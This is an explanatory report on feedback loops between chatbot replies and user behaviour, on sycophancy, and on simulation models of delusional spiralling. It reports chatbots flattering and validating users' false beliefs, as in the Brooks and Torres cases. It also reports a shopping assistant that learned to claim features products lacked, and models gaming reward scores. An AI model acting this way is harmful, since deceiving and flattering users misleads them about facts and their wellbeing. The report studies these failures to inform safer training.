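# Feedback Loops Between AI Outputs and Human Behaviour as a Safety Problem

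## Why the safety of a reply depends on what the user does next

A feedback loop forms between an AI system and its user when the system's output changes what the person believes, wants or does, and the person's reaction changes the system's next output. Every conversation with a chatbot is such a loop. This is a safety problem because a series of exchanges can end badly even if each reply looks fine on its own. Work on the problem draws on machine learning and on control engineering, the discipline behind autopilots and automatic braking. Machine learning researchers have mostly tried to make chatbots safe by adjusting their outputs, while control engineers have tried to keep a machine and the people around it safe over time. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, tried to combine the two approaches. They argued that nobody can work out the consequences of an AI's output from the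 output alone, because those consequences depend on how people respond.

### What fine-tuning measures

A language model fresh from its first training can continue a text, and little more. Developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it, and the best-known recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read a prompt and two candidate replies and pick the better one; often a second AI model does the picking instead. Developers then fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number, so that the preferred replies get the higher numbers. The usual assumption is that a rater who has prompt $x$ picks reply $y_1$ over reply $y_2$ with probability

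$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards mean a coin flip, and a large gap means near-certainty. Finally, the developers train the chatbot to write replies that earn a high reward. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, drops the separate reward model and pushes the chatbot directly towards the preferred reply and away from the rejected one.

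The basic training record is a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected reply, with no entry for what the user did next. Output-level fine-tuning is a convenient name for training that scores or compares individual replies but does not score what users later do. The prompt may contain a long conversation, so a model can learn to take earlier turns into account. But according to *MUSIC* (2025), a paper on reward models for longer conversations, the widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs, or of conversations that differ only in the last turn.

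*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's safety training for GPT-5. Each reply received a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward was their product. Both scores depend only on the prompt and the final response. Under the scoring rules, a reply is unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, and it can earn helpfulness by supporting the user's underlying well-being. This kind of training can therefore take consequences into account, but only as a grader predicts them from the text, and nobody later checks those predictions.

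### The popcorn and the car

Bajcsy and Fisac's main illustration is a child, home without parents, who asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. After checking that there is a microwave, the chatbot tells the child to pour about a quarter of a cup of kernels into a bowl, cover the bowl with a plate, and microwave it for about four minutes. Each instruction is ordinary, but the child has picked a metal bowl, which can spark and start a fire.

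The example is invented, and a careful rater could have preferred a reply that specified a microwave-safe bowl over one that just said "take a bowl". When Bajcsy and Fisac pasted the conversation into GPT-4 and asked whether the user might have come to harm, an unsuitable bowl was the first item on its list. The model had the relevant knowledge, but to use it before replying, it would have needed to consider what this child was likely to do with the instruction. "Take a bowl" is good advice for an adult with ceramic bowls, but its safety for a child depends on which bowls are in the kitchen, which one the child would grab, and whether the child knows about metal and microwaves.

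Control engineers have a vocabulary for this. The *state* is whatever about the situation matters for what happens next. Here it includes the bowl, the microwave and the *user state*, meaning the child's beliefs, wants and mood, most of which the AI cannot observe. An *action* is a move by either party, such as a message from the chatbot or the choice of a bowl. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each situation; the trained chatbot is one policy, and the child follows another that the AI does not know. The *dynamics* are the rule, certain or probabilistic, by which the present state and the actions produce the next state:

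$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t,\ a_t^{\text{AI}},\ a_t^{\text{human}})$$

The interaction is a *closed loop* because the child's "done, what now?" goes back into the chatbot and changes its next message. Output-level fine-tuning adjusts the chatbot's policy but ignores $f$, except when a rater happens to imagine it.

Bajcsy and Fisac compare the popcorn example to a self-driving car that approaches stopped traffic at speed. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second and can slow by 6 metres per second every second, so it needs 75 metres to stop. If it is still at full speed 60 metres from the queue, a test that only checks for collisions would pass it, because it hasn't hit anything yet. But even with full braking, it will hit the queue at about 13 metres per second. It needed to brake earlier, when keeping up its speed still looked harmless.

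The popcorn conversation has a more forgiving deadline. The chatbot can still prevent harm in its message about the four minutes, because the microwave is off until then. After that, the child has no reason to write again before the popcorn is ready, so the chatbot can't intervene. The bigger difference is that the deadline is harder to calculate. Stopping distance follows from physics, but the deadline in a conversation depends on what one particular person will do, which the AI has to predict from a few lines of text. Bajcsy and Fisac respond by modelling the interaction as a game in which the AI plans against the worst behaviour it can reasonably expect.

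### Values and needs

That pessimism would be absurd if applied to everything a user might dislike, so Bajcsy and Fisac separate *values* from *needs*. The AI should maximise values, such as usefulness or enjoyment, and can reasonably give up a little of one for more of another, but it must never violate needs. Their examples of violations are physical injury, financial ruin, social ostracism and psychological harm. A need can also be specific to one person, as with a severe food allergy. They define safety as meeting critical needs at all times.

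Multiplying helpfulness by safety in the reward does not make safety a strict requirement, even though a seriously unsafe reply earns nothing, because training raises the average reward. Suppose one style of answering scores a full 1 for helpfulness but is seriously unsafe one time in fifty. Its average reward is 0.98, so it beats a more careful style that is never unsafe but scores 0.9 for helpfulness. Under a hard constraint on safety, the careful style would win. A heavy enough penalty for unsafe replies would also make it win, but a gain in helpfulness could still outweigh a small enough risk.

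The line between the two is harder to draw in practice than in the mathematics. A burned child is clearly on the side of needs, but distress is harder to classify. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that good therapists and mentors earn trust partly by saying what people would rather not hear, and a rule against ever upsetting the user would forbid that. A guarantee against psychological harm means little until somebody decides when temporary distress becomes harm.

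### Three loops at different speeds

The popcorn loop closes within minutes. During a single conversation the model stays fixed, but the text it works from and the user both change. Length alone can make replies less safe. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

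Another feedback loop develops over weeks of use. The user may return more reliant on the assistant or more confident in a shaky belief, and a memory feature may carry over details from earlier conversations. Anderson and colleagues describe someone who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is kind and may well be true, but hearing it for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation. A rater comparing two replies would have no reason to penalise that answer. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety work has concentrated on harms visible at one moment and neglected those that accumulate across sessions (uninterrupted stretches of conversation). The controlled studies it lists follow people for three to twelve weeks.

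The slowest loop works through retraining. Developers train the next model on users' reactions, so one person's thumbs-up changes the replies other people get. The famous example is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which the company withdrew for excessive flattery. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this loop as an experiment. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on ratings that 1,500 people had given to chatbot replies, then brought 530 of the raters back two years later to talk to tuned and untuned versions without knowing which was which. The raters preferred the tuned models, which were also wordier, more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and more sycophantic, meaning readier to agree with or validate people regardless of what is true or good for them. The experiment took participants 52 minutes on average, so it can show that people reward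 these traits in the short run but not what months of exposure would do.

These loops need separate attention. Teaching a model to say "microwave-safe" does not help the person seeking reassurance, and the next round of training on ratings could undo a fix for either problem.

### Training on whole conversations

The best objection to Bajcsy and Fisac's critique is that developers don't have to score one reply at a time. Reinforcement learning was designed for sequences of decisions. If developers reward the model at the end of a conversation, the algorithm should learn which early replies lead to good endings, without control theory.

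Some evidence supports the objection. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) reports an experiment with simulated users in which optimising each reply separately could make a five-turn conversation worse, because some replies were acceptable individually but harmful in sequence. A system that learned from a score for the whole conversation did best. *CollabLLM* (2025) describes a method that simulates how a conversation might continue after a candidate reply and rewards the reply for its estimated contribution to the whole conversation. In a study with 201 people, the method raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%.

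Both methods rely on a *user simulator*, a model that stands in for a human user during training or testing, and the results depend heavily on its quality. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained several copies of one assistant on whole-conversation scores, varying only the simulator, and tested the copies on 283 people. Training against a language model that merely role-played a user produced no measurable improvement, with people preferring the trained assistant to the original 50.6% of the time. With a simulator fitted to real users' messages, the figure was 58.1%. Suh and colleagues explain the gap by the fact that the user's reaction determines where the conversation goes next. Role-playing models are predictable, while real people rephrase confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. An assistant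 trained on whole conversations with an unrealistic simulator can therefore still learn the wrong dynamics, $f$.

Training on longer conversations also doesn't help if replies are still scored the same way. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), the reward for a conversation was the average of the scores for its replies, and the model gamed it with some of the same tricks as in single-reply training, such as stacking up questions. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a more useful extension. The company trained ChatGPT to recognise warning signs that build up within and across conversations. In its internal tests of long conversations, safe responses rose by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. This is a real gain in recognising risk from what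 the user has already said, but the tests measured only whether the model gave the intended response, not what the person did after receiving it.

So the objection succeeds only where the score reflects what later happens to the user. A few groups have tried scoring replies this way in simulation. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) favours tutoring replies after which a simulated student gets the next answer right, but leaves testing with real students to future work. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used a language model as the listener and measured how far its beliefs ended up from the facts, for instance after a chat with someone selling a house. They trained the speaker, also a language model, to keep that distance small, and deception fell by 77.6%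 compared with other instruction-tuned models.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), from a group that includes Fisac, is the most direct test. Liang and colleagues built a shopping assistant that knows the features of three products, which the customer does not. The customer has a requirement, such as an 8K television. Buying something that lacks it scores −1, buying nothing scores 0, and buying something suitable scores up to 1, depending on the price. When they trained the assistant on simulated customers' ratings at the end of the chat, satisfaction rose but the real value of the purchases fell below zero. The assistant had learned to claim features the products did not have.

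Their remedy was to simulate the purchase and its result, and collect the rating after that. A customer who rates the chat on the spot is rating a prediction ("this television will suit me") that the assistant itself has just shaped. The simulated outcome comes from a model that does not take the assistant's claims as input, so the assistant gains nothing by distorting them. The group then tried both versions on 200 people:

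| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once the outcome was known (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The top row shows that people could hardly tell the two assistants apart right after the chat, so training on their feedback at that point would not have favoured the honest one. Still, purchases are among the easiest outcomes to judge, because a product either meets the requirement or does not, and this can be checked against a table in seconds. The training also raised average value rather than ensuring that each user's needs were met, and a regret rate of 0.23 would be far too high if the failure were a kitchen fire.

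No such table exists for the reassurance-seeker. If things have gone wrong after six weeks, somebody has to work out which of several hundred messages contributed, a problem reinforcement learning researchers call credit assignment. Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to get a longer-range signal. The easiest is to score single replies for habits that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone live with ambiguity. This still measures only outputs, and someone must first show that those habits predict how people fare. A harder option is to use a model that predicts a conversation's outcome from its opening part. The hardest is to compare whole conversations by how they turned out, which requires asking people days or weeks later. Critics object that such follow-ups would be noisy and invasive. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and propose opt-in and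 minimal data collection. They answer that the present alternative is to optimise for engagement, which also shapes people's lives and which nobody audits.

That answer does not make the follow-ups less noisy, but it is right about which data are easy to get. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a recommender designed to keep people using Pinterest, the image-sharing site. It learns from what real users do later in a session, and counts very brief looks at an image against a recommendation because they tend to come before people leave.

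## How repeated agreement can entrench a false belief

A conversation can change a user's beliefs within minutes, and researchers have found beliefs easier to model mathematically than moods or wants. They developed these models after a series of news stories in 2025 about people who had talked to ChatGPT for weeks and become certain of plainly false things. Researchers use the term *delusional spiralling* for growing confidence in an outlandish belief over a long exchange with a chatbot. The leading suspected cause is sycophancy.

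### Torres and Brooks

Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, had used ChatGPT since 2024 for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May 2025, he started discussing simulation theory, the idea that we live in a digital copy of the world, with the chatbot (*They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling*, The Star, 2025, reprinted from The New York Times). Longreads (2025) quotes a reply he got about this world: "It was built to contain you. But it failed. You're waking up." Torres came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. *The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) recounts that he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. The technology writer John Gruber (2025) objected that the Times report had plenty of evidence of ChatGPT feeding Torres's delusions but none of ChatGPT causing them.

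The case of Allan Brooks is better documented, because he gave reporters his whole chat history. Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter who lives near Toronto, asked ChatGPT about the number pi in May 2025 after watching a video with his son. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, another reprint from the Times, describes the next three weeks. Brooks remarked that existing mathematics looked like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". He soon believed he had found a formula that could break the encryption protecting global payments, and wrote to the US National Security Agency to warn it. He sent ChatGPT 90,000 words and received more than a million in reply. He also asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT reassured him. He stopped believing the theory when he described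 it in a fresh conversation with Google's chatbot, Gemini, which put the chance of it being true close to zero.

A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat saw signs of a manic episode and noted that Brooks had been using cannabis. Brooks's own therapist later thought he was neither psychotic nor clinically delusional. Cases like these can't establish cause, because nobody knows how Brooks would have fared with a less agreeable chatbot. Researchers can make that comparison thousands of times in a simulation, but only by replacing Brooks with a much simpler model of a person.

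### One round of conversation

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built such a simulation. Their user is unsure about a single yes-or-no matter, $H$. In their example, vaccines are safe if $H=1$ and dangerous if $H=0$. The truth is always $H=1$, and the user starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, picked at random in proportion to their belief. Someone who is 70% sure of $H=0$ voices it 70% of the time.
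2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each is a 1 with probability 3/5 if $H=1$, and with probability 2/5 if $H=0$. So even though vaccines are safe, two facts in five are 0s: true, but misleading, like a genuine report of a bad reaction.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. Some of the time it is impartial, and picks one of the two at random. The rest of the time, a share called $\pi$, it flatters, and reports whatever most supports the opinion the user has just voiced, inventing a fact if it has to.
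4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence.

The last step is easiest to follow in odds. A reported 0 is one and a half times as likely if $H=0$ as if $H=1$, so it multiplies the odds on the false belief:

$$\frac{P(H=0)}{P(H=1)} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{P(H=0)}{P(H=1)} \times \frac{3/5}{2/5}$$

A reported 1 divides the odds of the falsehood by 1.5. A user who starts from even odds and sees eleven more 0s than 1s becomes 98.9% confident in the falsehood, and twelve more 0s than 1s raises that to 99.2%. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a *catastrophic* spiral if the user's confidence passes 99% at any point.

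This user makes no arithmetic errors and does not want flattery. The user's only mistake is to assume that the chatbot is impartial. The opinion the user states in step 1 affects which fact the chatbot returns in step 3, and the user then completes the loop by treating that fact as new evidence.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven values of $\pi$. With an impartial chatbot, catastrophic spirals were very rare, though an unlucky run of facts could still produce one. With a chatbot that always flattered, half the users ended up certain of the falsehood. Such a chatbot's reports don't depend on the truth, so a user's final belief depends on the opinions they happen to voice early on. Even at $\pi=0.1$, the rate of catastrophic spirals was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. Konigsberg rebuilt the simulation with 50 rounds per conversation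 and got much the same curve, with 44.5% of users deluded at $\pi=0.8$.

The group also tested a chatbot that invented facts just as often, but at random rather than to match the user's opinion. It caused fewer spirals at every setting. So falsehoods do harm by themselves, and fitting them to what the user has just said increases the harm.

### The tipping point

Even if a chatbot is stopped from inventing things, it can still choose which true fact to report from the two it has drawn. The following calculation of that choice's effect is original to this report but uses the settings of Chandra and colleagues. It assumes an unsuspecting user and a chatbot that always flatters but never lies.

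Suppose the user voices the false belief. The chatbot will report a 0 if it has one, and it lacks one only when both facts are 1s, which happens with probability $0.6^2 = 0.36$. So the user sees a misleading fact with probability 0.64. If the user voices the true belief instead, the chatbot reports a 0 only when it has nothing else, with probability $0.4^2 = 0.16$. A user who gives the falsehood probability $p$ therefore sees a misleading fact with probability

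$$0.64\,p + 0.16\,(1-p) = 0.16 + 0.48\,p$$

On average, the belief drifts towards the falsehood when this is more than one half, which happens once $p$ passes $0.34/0.48$, or about 71%. Below that point, it drifts on average towards the truth.

At $p = 0.5$ the formula gives 0.40, the same rate at which an impartial chatbot reports misleading facts, so in the first round the flatterer does no more harm than the impartial chatbot. The two differ only once the user's belief shifts, because the flatterer's rate of misleading facts changes with that belief. An early lead of two misleading facts raises the user's belief in the false claim to 69%, just short of the tipping point, and a lead of three raises it to 77%, past that point.

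The same arithmetic gives the chance that a user becomes 99% sure of the falsehood before becoming 99% sure of the truth, if the conversation runs until one or the other happens:

| First facts reported | Belief in the falsehood | Chance of ending up sure of it: truthful flatterer | Same chance: impartial chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pointing to the truth | 31% | 3% | 0.3% |
| One pointing to the truth | 40% | 7% | 0.5% |
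| None yet | 50% | 15% | 0.8% |
| One misleading | 60% | 27% | 1.2% |
| Two misleading | 69% | 42% | 1.7% |
| Three misleading | 77% | 57% | 2.6% |

Two people who ask a flattering chatbot the same question and reason in the same way can face a 3% or a 42% risk of becoming sure of something false, depending on the first two facts they happen to see. With an impartial chatbot, later facts nearly always correct a misleading start. The flattering chatbot makes that correction harder, even though it says nothing false. About 85% of its users still become sure of the truth, so a test based on the average user would pass it.

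### Choosing among true facts

In the group's simulations, banning invention substantially reduced the rate of catastrophic spirals, but the rate still rose with $\pi$ and was significantly above the impartial baseline even at $\pi=0.1$.

The ban works less well the more facts the chatbot has to choose from. With two facts per round, the tipping point is 71%. By the same calculation, it falls to 54% with five facts and to just above 50% with ten, the tipping point for a chatbot free to make things up. On most questions people argue about, a chatbot connected to a search engine has far more than ten facts to choose from. If it picks facts to please an unsuspecting user, requiring a real source for every statement gives that user very little protection.

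*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots were asked questions about the news that contained a planted falsehood. The models tended to accept the user's version of events and then look for material consistent with it. Gemini 3 Pro, the best at detecting the falsehoods, accepted them 20% of the time, and GPT-5 accepted them 64% of the time.

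The closest test on people comes from Batista and Griffiths's *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026). They gave 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind it. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but a natural guess is "numbers that go up by two". Over three rounds, each person told a chatbot their guess, rated their confidence in it, and got another sequence that fitted the rule. One version of the chatbot had instructions to pick sequences that also fitted the guess, such as 8-10-12. Another took even numbers from a random list and ignored the guess. A third was GPT-5.1 with no instructions on how to choose sequences.

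| Chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Told to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1, left to itself | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one told to confirm people's guesses, and people came away from it slightly more confident in a rule that was nearly always wrong. A fourth version, told to contradict the guess, did not do much better, at 14.1%. Evidence that did not depend on what the person had said helped most, as the simulation suggested. The task took about five minutes and participants had no stake in the result, so it shows the mechanism working on a guess about numbers, which is very different from a belief that someone would give up their family for.

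Batista and Griffiths also prove a result consistent with the simulations. If a chatbot draws its examples from whatever hypothesis the user has just voiced, each user grows increasingly certain, but the average belief across many users does not change.

### Users who know about the flattery

Chandra and colleagues' other remedy was to warn the user. Their warned user knows exactly how the chatbot flatters but not how often. The user starts by treating every value of $\pi$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then revises their beliefs about $H$ and $\pi$ together after each reply. If the replies agree with the user suspiciously often, the user raises their estimate of $\pi$ and gives the replies less weight.

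Warning users works very well, better than the paper's headline suggests. The rate of catastrophic spirals among warned users was still significantly above the baseline when $\pi$ was between 0.1 and 0.5, and fell again from 0.6 upwards because constant flattery is easy to detect. But PPC Land, a trade news site, points out that the graph axis runs up to 0.6 for unsuspecting users and only 0.015 for warned users. In Konigsberg's version, fewer than 0.2% of warned users ended up deluded.

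The ceiling is low for a mathematical reason. If someone starts at even odds and understands how their evidence is produced, then whenever they say they are 99% sure, they are right at least 99 times for each time they are wrong. So no source of evidence could make them that confident of a falsehood in more than about one conversation in 99, averaged over the flattery rates they thought possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates matter with a billion users, since 0.1% of them is a million people. That's true, but in this model even a perfectly impartial chatbot misleads nearly 1% of unsuspecting users by bad luck, so the model's percentages can't be used to estimate how many people chatbots mislead.

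Warning users about flattery does not show them what is true. When an AI flatters heavily, a warned user learns to ignore it and stays near 50% confidence.

When Chandra and colleagues combined the two remedies, they found that a warned user was *more* likely to spiral with a flatterer that reported only true facts than with one that could invent them. They suggest that selecting facts is harder to detect than inventing them, and the settings support this. A constant flatterer that can invent facts always agrees with the user. One limited to true facts agrees 64% of the time when the user states the falsehood and 84% of the time when the user states the truth, compared with 40% and 60% for an impartial chatbot. Because the truthful flatterer sometimes has to disagree, it looks more like an honest source, so the user keeps listening. Spirals were still rarer than among unsuspecting users.

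Real people who notice flattery don't always discount it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what users write about ChatGPT's sycophancy. About 10% of the discussions were positive about it, while only about 1.3% described a loss of trust. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that Brooks asked the chatbot whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop, and later called it a "hype man", to which it agreed. But he kept asking the chatbot whether he could trust it. An ideal user who had been warned about flattery would instead have looked at the record and noticed that every reality check had produced the answer he was hoping for.

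### Evidence from outside the chat

The model's biggest gap is its assumption that the user learns about $H$ only from the chatbot. Suppose that in each round the user also gets one independent fact, from a newspaper or a friend, that wasn't chosen to please them. By the arithmetic above, this raises the tipping point for the truthful flatterer from 71% to about 92%. With two such facts per round there is no tipping point, and the average drift is towards the truth whatever the user believes. If the chatbot can also invent facts, removing the tipping point takes more than five independent facts per round. The danger therefore depends heavily on how much of a person's evidence comes through the chat. Someone who occasionally asks a chatbot about vaccines hears plenty about them elsewhere, whereas Brooks spent 300 hours in three weeks on a theory that nobody else was discussing.

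Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, put outside evidence into a model that changes continuously instead of in rounds. They track the logarithm of the odds on the false belief, here written $L$, so that $L=0$ means undecided. In the simplest case, with no outside evidence yet,

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = aL - 2r\sinh L$$

The term with $r$ is the user's tendency to drift back towards doubt. The term with $a$ is the feedback, which is how strongly the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by how much the user enjoys the flattery. Near $L=0$, $\sinh L$ is almost equal to $L$, so the right-hand side is about $(a-2r)L$. Small leanings therefore die away if $a$ is below $2r$, but if $a$ is above $2r$, they grow until the belief settles at one of two extremes. Strong independent evidence can push the user out of the false extreme to the other side. Evidence cherry-picked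 by the chatbot has the opposite effect because it adds to $a$.

The user in Chandra's model never forgets a fact and has no tendency to return to doubt, which makes certainty easier to reach. Ghosh and colleagues are probably right that people have some such tendency. But nobody has measured $a$ or $r$ in anyone, so the threshold at $2r$ is a claim about the shape of the process, and its numerical value is unknown.

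Outside evidence also has to persuade the user, and in Brooks's case much of it did not. His older brother told him to snap out of it. According to Milton, Brooks reported this to the chatbot, which sympathised, explained why he was not having delusions of grandeur, and offered to help him write a simpler version of the story for his brother. The silence of the experts he wrote to might have counted as evidence against his belief, but the chatbot said they were silent because his findings were so serious. His friends were excited, and some came to share the belief.

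Consulting a second chatbot doesn't always provide an independent opinion. In Milton's account, Brooks had taken his theory to Gemini about a week before the episode ended, and it had answered that if the theory held up, he would be a mind almost without precedent. He got the answer that ended his belief only when he asked again with a neutral, hypothetical question. In a related test, the Times gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the middle of the ChatGPT conversation to continue, and both carried on much as ChatGPT had. An outside source helps if it is independent of the user's framing, and a chatbot continuing the same enthusiastic conversation is not.

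### What a misled user passes on

Other people can adopt a user's false belief as well as correct it. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), a second paper by Ghosh's group, criticises earlier work for leaving other people out, and models users in a social network where each is drawn towards the views of their contacts. In this model, a few well-connected "teachers" who learn the truth can correct a delusion shared by the whole network. Their success is unsurprising, because the model assumes that teachers ignore everyone else's opinion and that their conviction grows at a steady rate for as long as the simulation runs.

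Konigsberg's extension gives a more pessimistic result. After 50 rounds with the chatbot, the user has ten rounds of honest conversation with a friend, who takes what the user says at face value. At $\pi=0.8$, the friend ends up 9.8 percentage points less confident of the truth than if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot. Warning the user reduces this loss only to 9.4 points. Konigsberg concludes that warned users protect themselves but almost nobody else.

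The number isn't enough to support that conclusion. A warned user who has learned to ignore the chatbot is left undecided and has nothing useful to pass on. On Konigsberg's settings, ten rounds with someone who knows the truth would bring the friend to about 65% on average, while ten rounds with someone completely undecided would leave the friend at 50%. This gap of about 15 points involves no false belief, so ignorance alone could account for all of the measured loss. Losing a good source of information is harmful, but it's a different harm from spreading a delusion. When the user was warned and the chatbot was limited to true facts, the loss was too small for Konigsberg to detect.

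### Outlandish beliefs, arbitrary settings and ordinary users

The simulated user starts undecided between two answers. This fits someone worried about a vaccine, but nobody starts out at 50% on whether they have broken the world's encryption. If the user initially gives the falsehood a 1% chance, the truthful flatterer's chance of making them sure of it drops from 15% to less than one in a million. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that a more sceptical starting point lowers the absolute rates, but say the comparisons between conditions still hold. Even so, the model as it stands does not explain how anyone comes to hold an outlandish belief. Brooks seems to have got there in stages, from a remark about dimensions to a new framework to a broken code, each a modest step from the one before. The model cannot represent this progression because it has only a single fixed question.

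The other settings are arbitrary too, as Chandra and colleagues say. For a realistic value of $\pi$, they cite Fanous and colleagues, who measured sycophancy rates between 50% and 70% in leading models. The truthful flatterer's tipping point would be 92% at a rate of 50% and 80% at a rate of 70%, and there would be no tipping point below a rate of about 42%. But Fanous and colleagues did not measure quite the same thing as $\pi$. According to Batista and Griffiths, the same work found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but a switch from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%.

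The unsuspecting user in Chandra and colleagues' model does the arithmetic perfectly but is more gullible about the source than many real users. This weakens their argument that if a perfect reasoner can spiral, ordinary people surely can. The strongest evidence that many real users are less gullible comes from an experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that ranged from investing money to sharing it with a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, and everyone made a final choice.

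The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions moved closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with people who had no chat. They should have moved further apart if they had taken the arguments at face value. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the opposite. A version instructed to flatter more weakened the effect but still did not drive people apart. People who used AI at least once a week converged more than the rest did. Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery, allow for it, and get useful information from what remains, so flattery does harm only when there is more of it than they are used to.

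This is good evidence against the idea that every chat with a flattering AI makes people more extreme. It is much weaker evidence about Brooks, because each conversation dealt with one decision and then ended, so no belief could build over hundreds of exchanges. An average over 1,500 people would also hide a small minority who went badly wrong, and most users do fine in the simulation with truthful facts too.

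The model is probably too optimistic because its chatbot flatters at a constant rate, whatever the user does. Ghosh and colleagues describe an extension by Gallacher in which the rate responds to how satisfied the user is, and the spirals develop faster. In real conversations, influence does seem to run both ways. In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a statistical model in which user and chatbot influence each other fitted the logs of delusional chats better than one with influence in only one direction.

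## What chat records and experiments show about mutual influence

By the end of a delusional spiral, the user and the chatbot are both writing as if the same false belief were true. Psychiatrists and AI researchers disagree about how this happens. The user and chatbot may reinforce each other, with each message making the next one more extreme. Or the chatbot may only reflect a delusion that would have developed anyway, much as a television does when a patient believes the newsreader is speaking to them. A less agreeable chatbot could interrupt mutual reinforcement, but it would do little about a delusion that never depended on the chatbot.

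### Reinforcement or reflection

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Technological folie à deux* that chatbots and their users can reinforce each other. *Folie à deux* is the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. In their account, chatbots learn to validate people because the raters who trained them preferred agreement. Chatbots also adapt to the conversation so far, so a paranoid message tends to draw a reply that fits it. Users give extra weight to whatever confirms their beliefs, and a fluent, confident reply can sound like an informed second opinion. They then express the strengthened belief in their next message. Dohnány and colleagues expect the loop to be most dangerous for isolated people and for people with psychosis, who tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence.

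They tested the idea on 300 simulated conversations. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played an employee whose team had gone to lunch without them, and another copy played the chatbot. The employee's initial level of paranoia varied, and the chatbot used one of six conversational styles, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A separate copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. More paranoid chatbot messages predicted more paranoid user messages on the next turn (regression coefficient 0.37), and the user's influence on the chatbot was slightly stronger (0.45).

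This simulation shows that two language models can drift together, but it is weak evidence about people, as Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge. The same model played both the user and the chatbot, so the simulated user probably had the same agreeableness that they wanted to study in the chatbot.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) presents the case for reflection without fully endorsing it. The paper describes a 26-year-old medical professional who had never had a psychotic episode. She was taking prescription stimulants and had gone 36 hours without sleep while on call when she asked GPT-4o whether her dead brother, a software engineer, had left a digital version of himself for her to find. ChatGPT replied that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. She kept pressing through another sleepless night. ChatGPT told her that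 "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she wasn't crazy, and within hours she was in a psychiatric hospital.

Her delusions cleared with medication but returned three months later. By then she had stopped the antipsychotic, resumed the stimulants and lost sleep again while travelling. She was also using a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the delusions came back largely without its encouragement.

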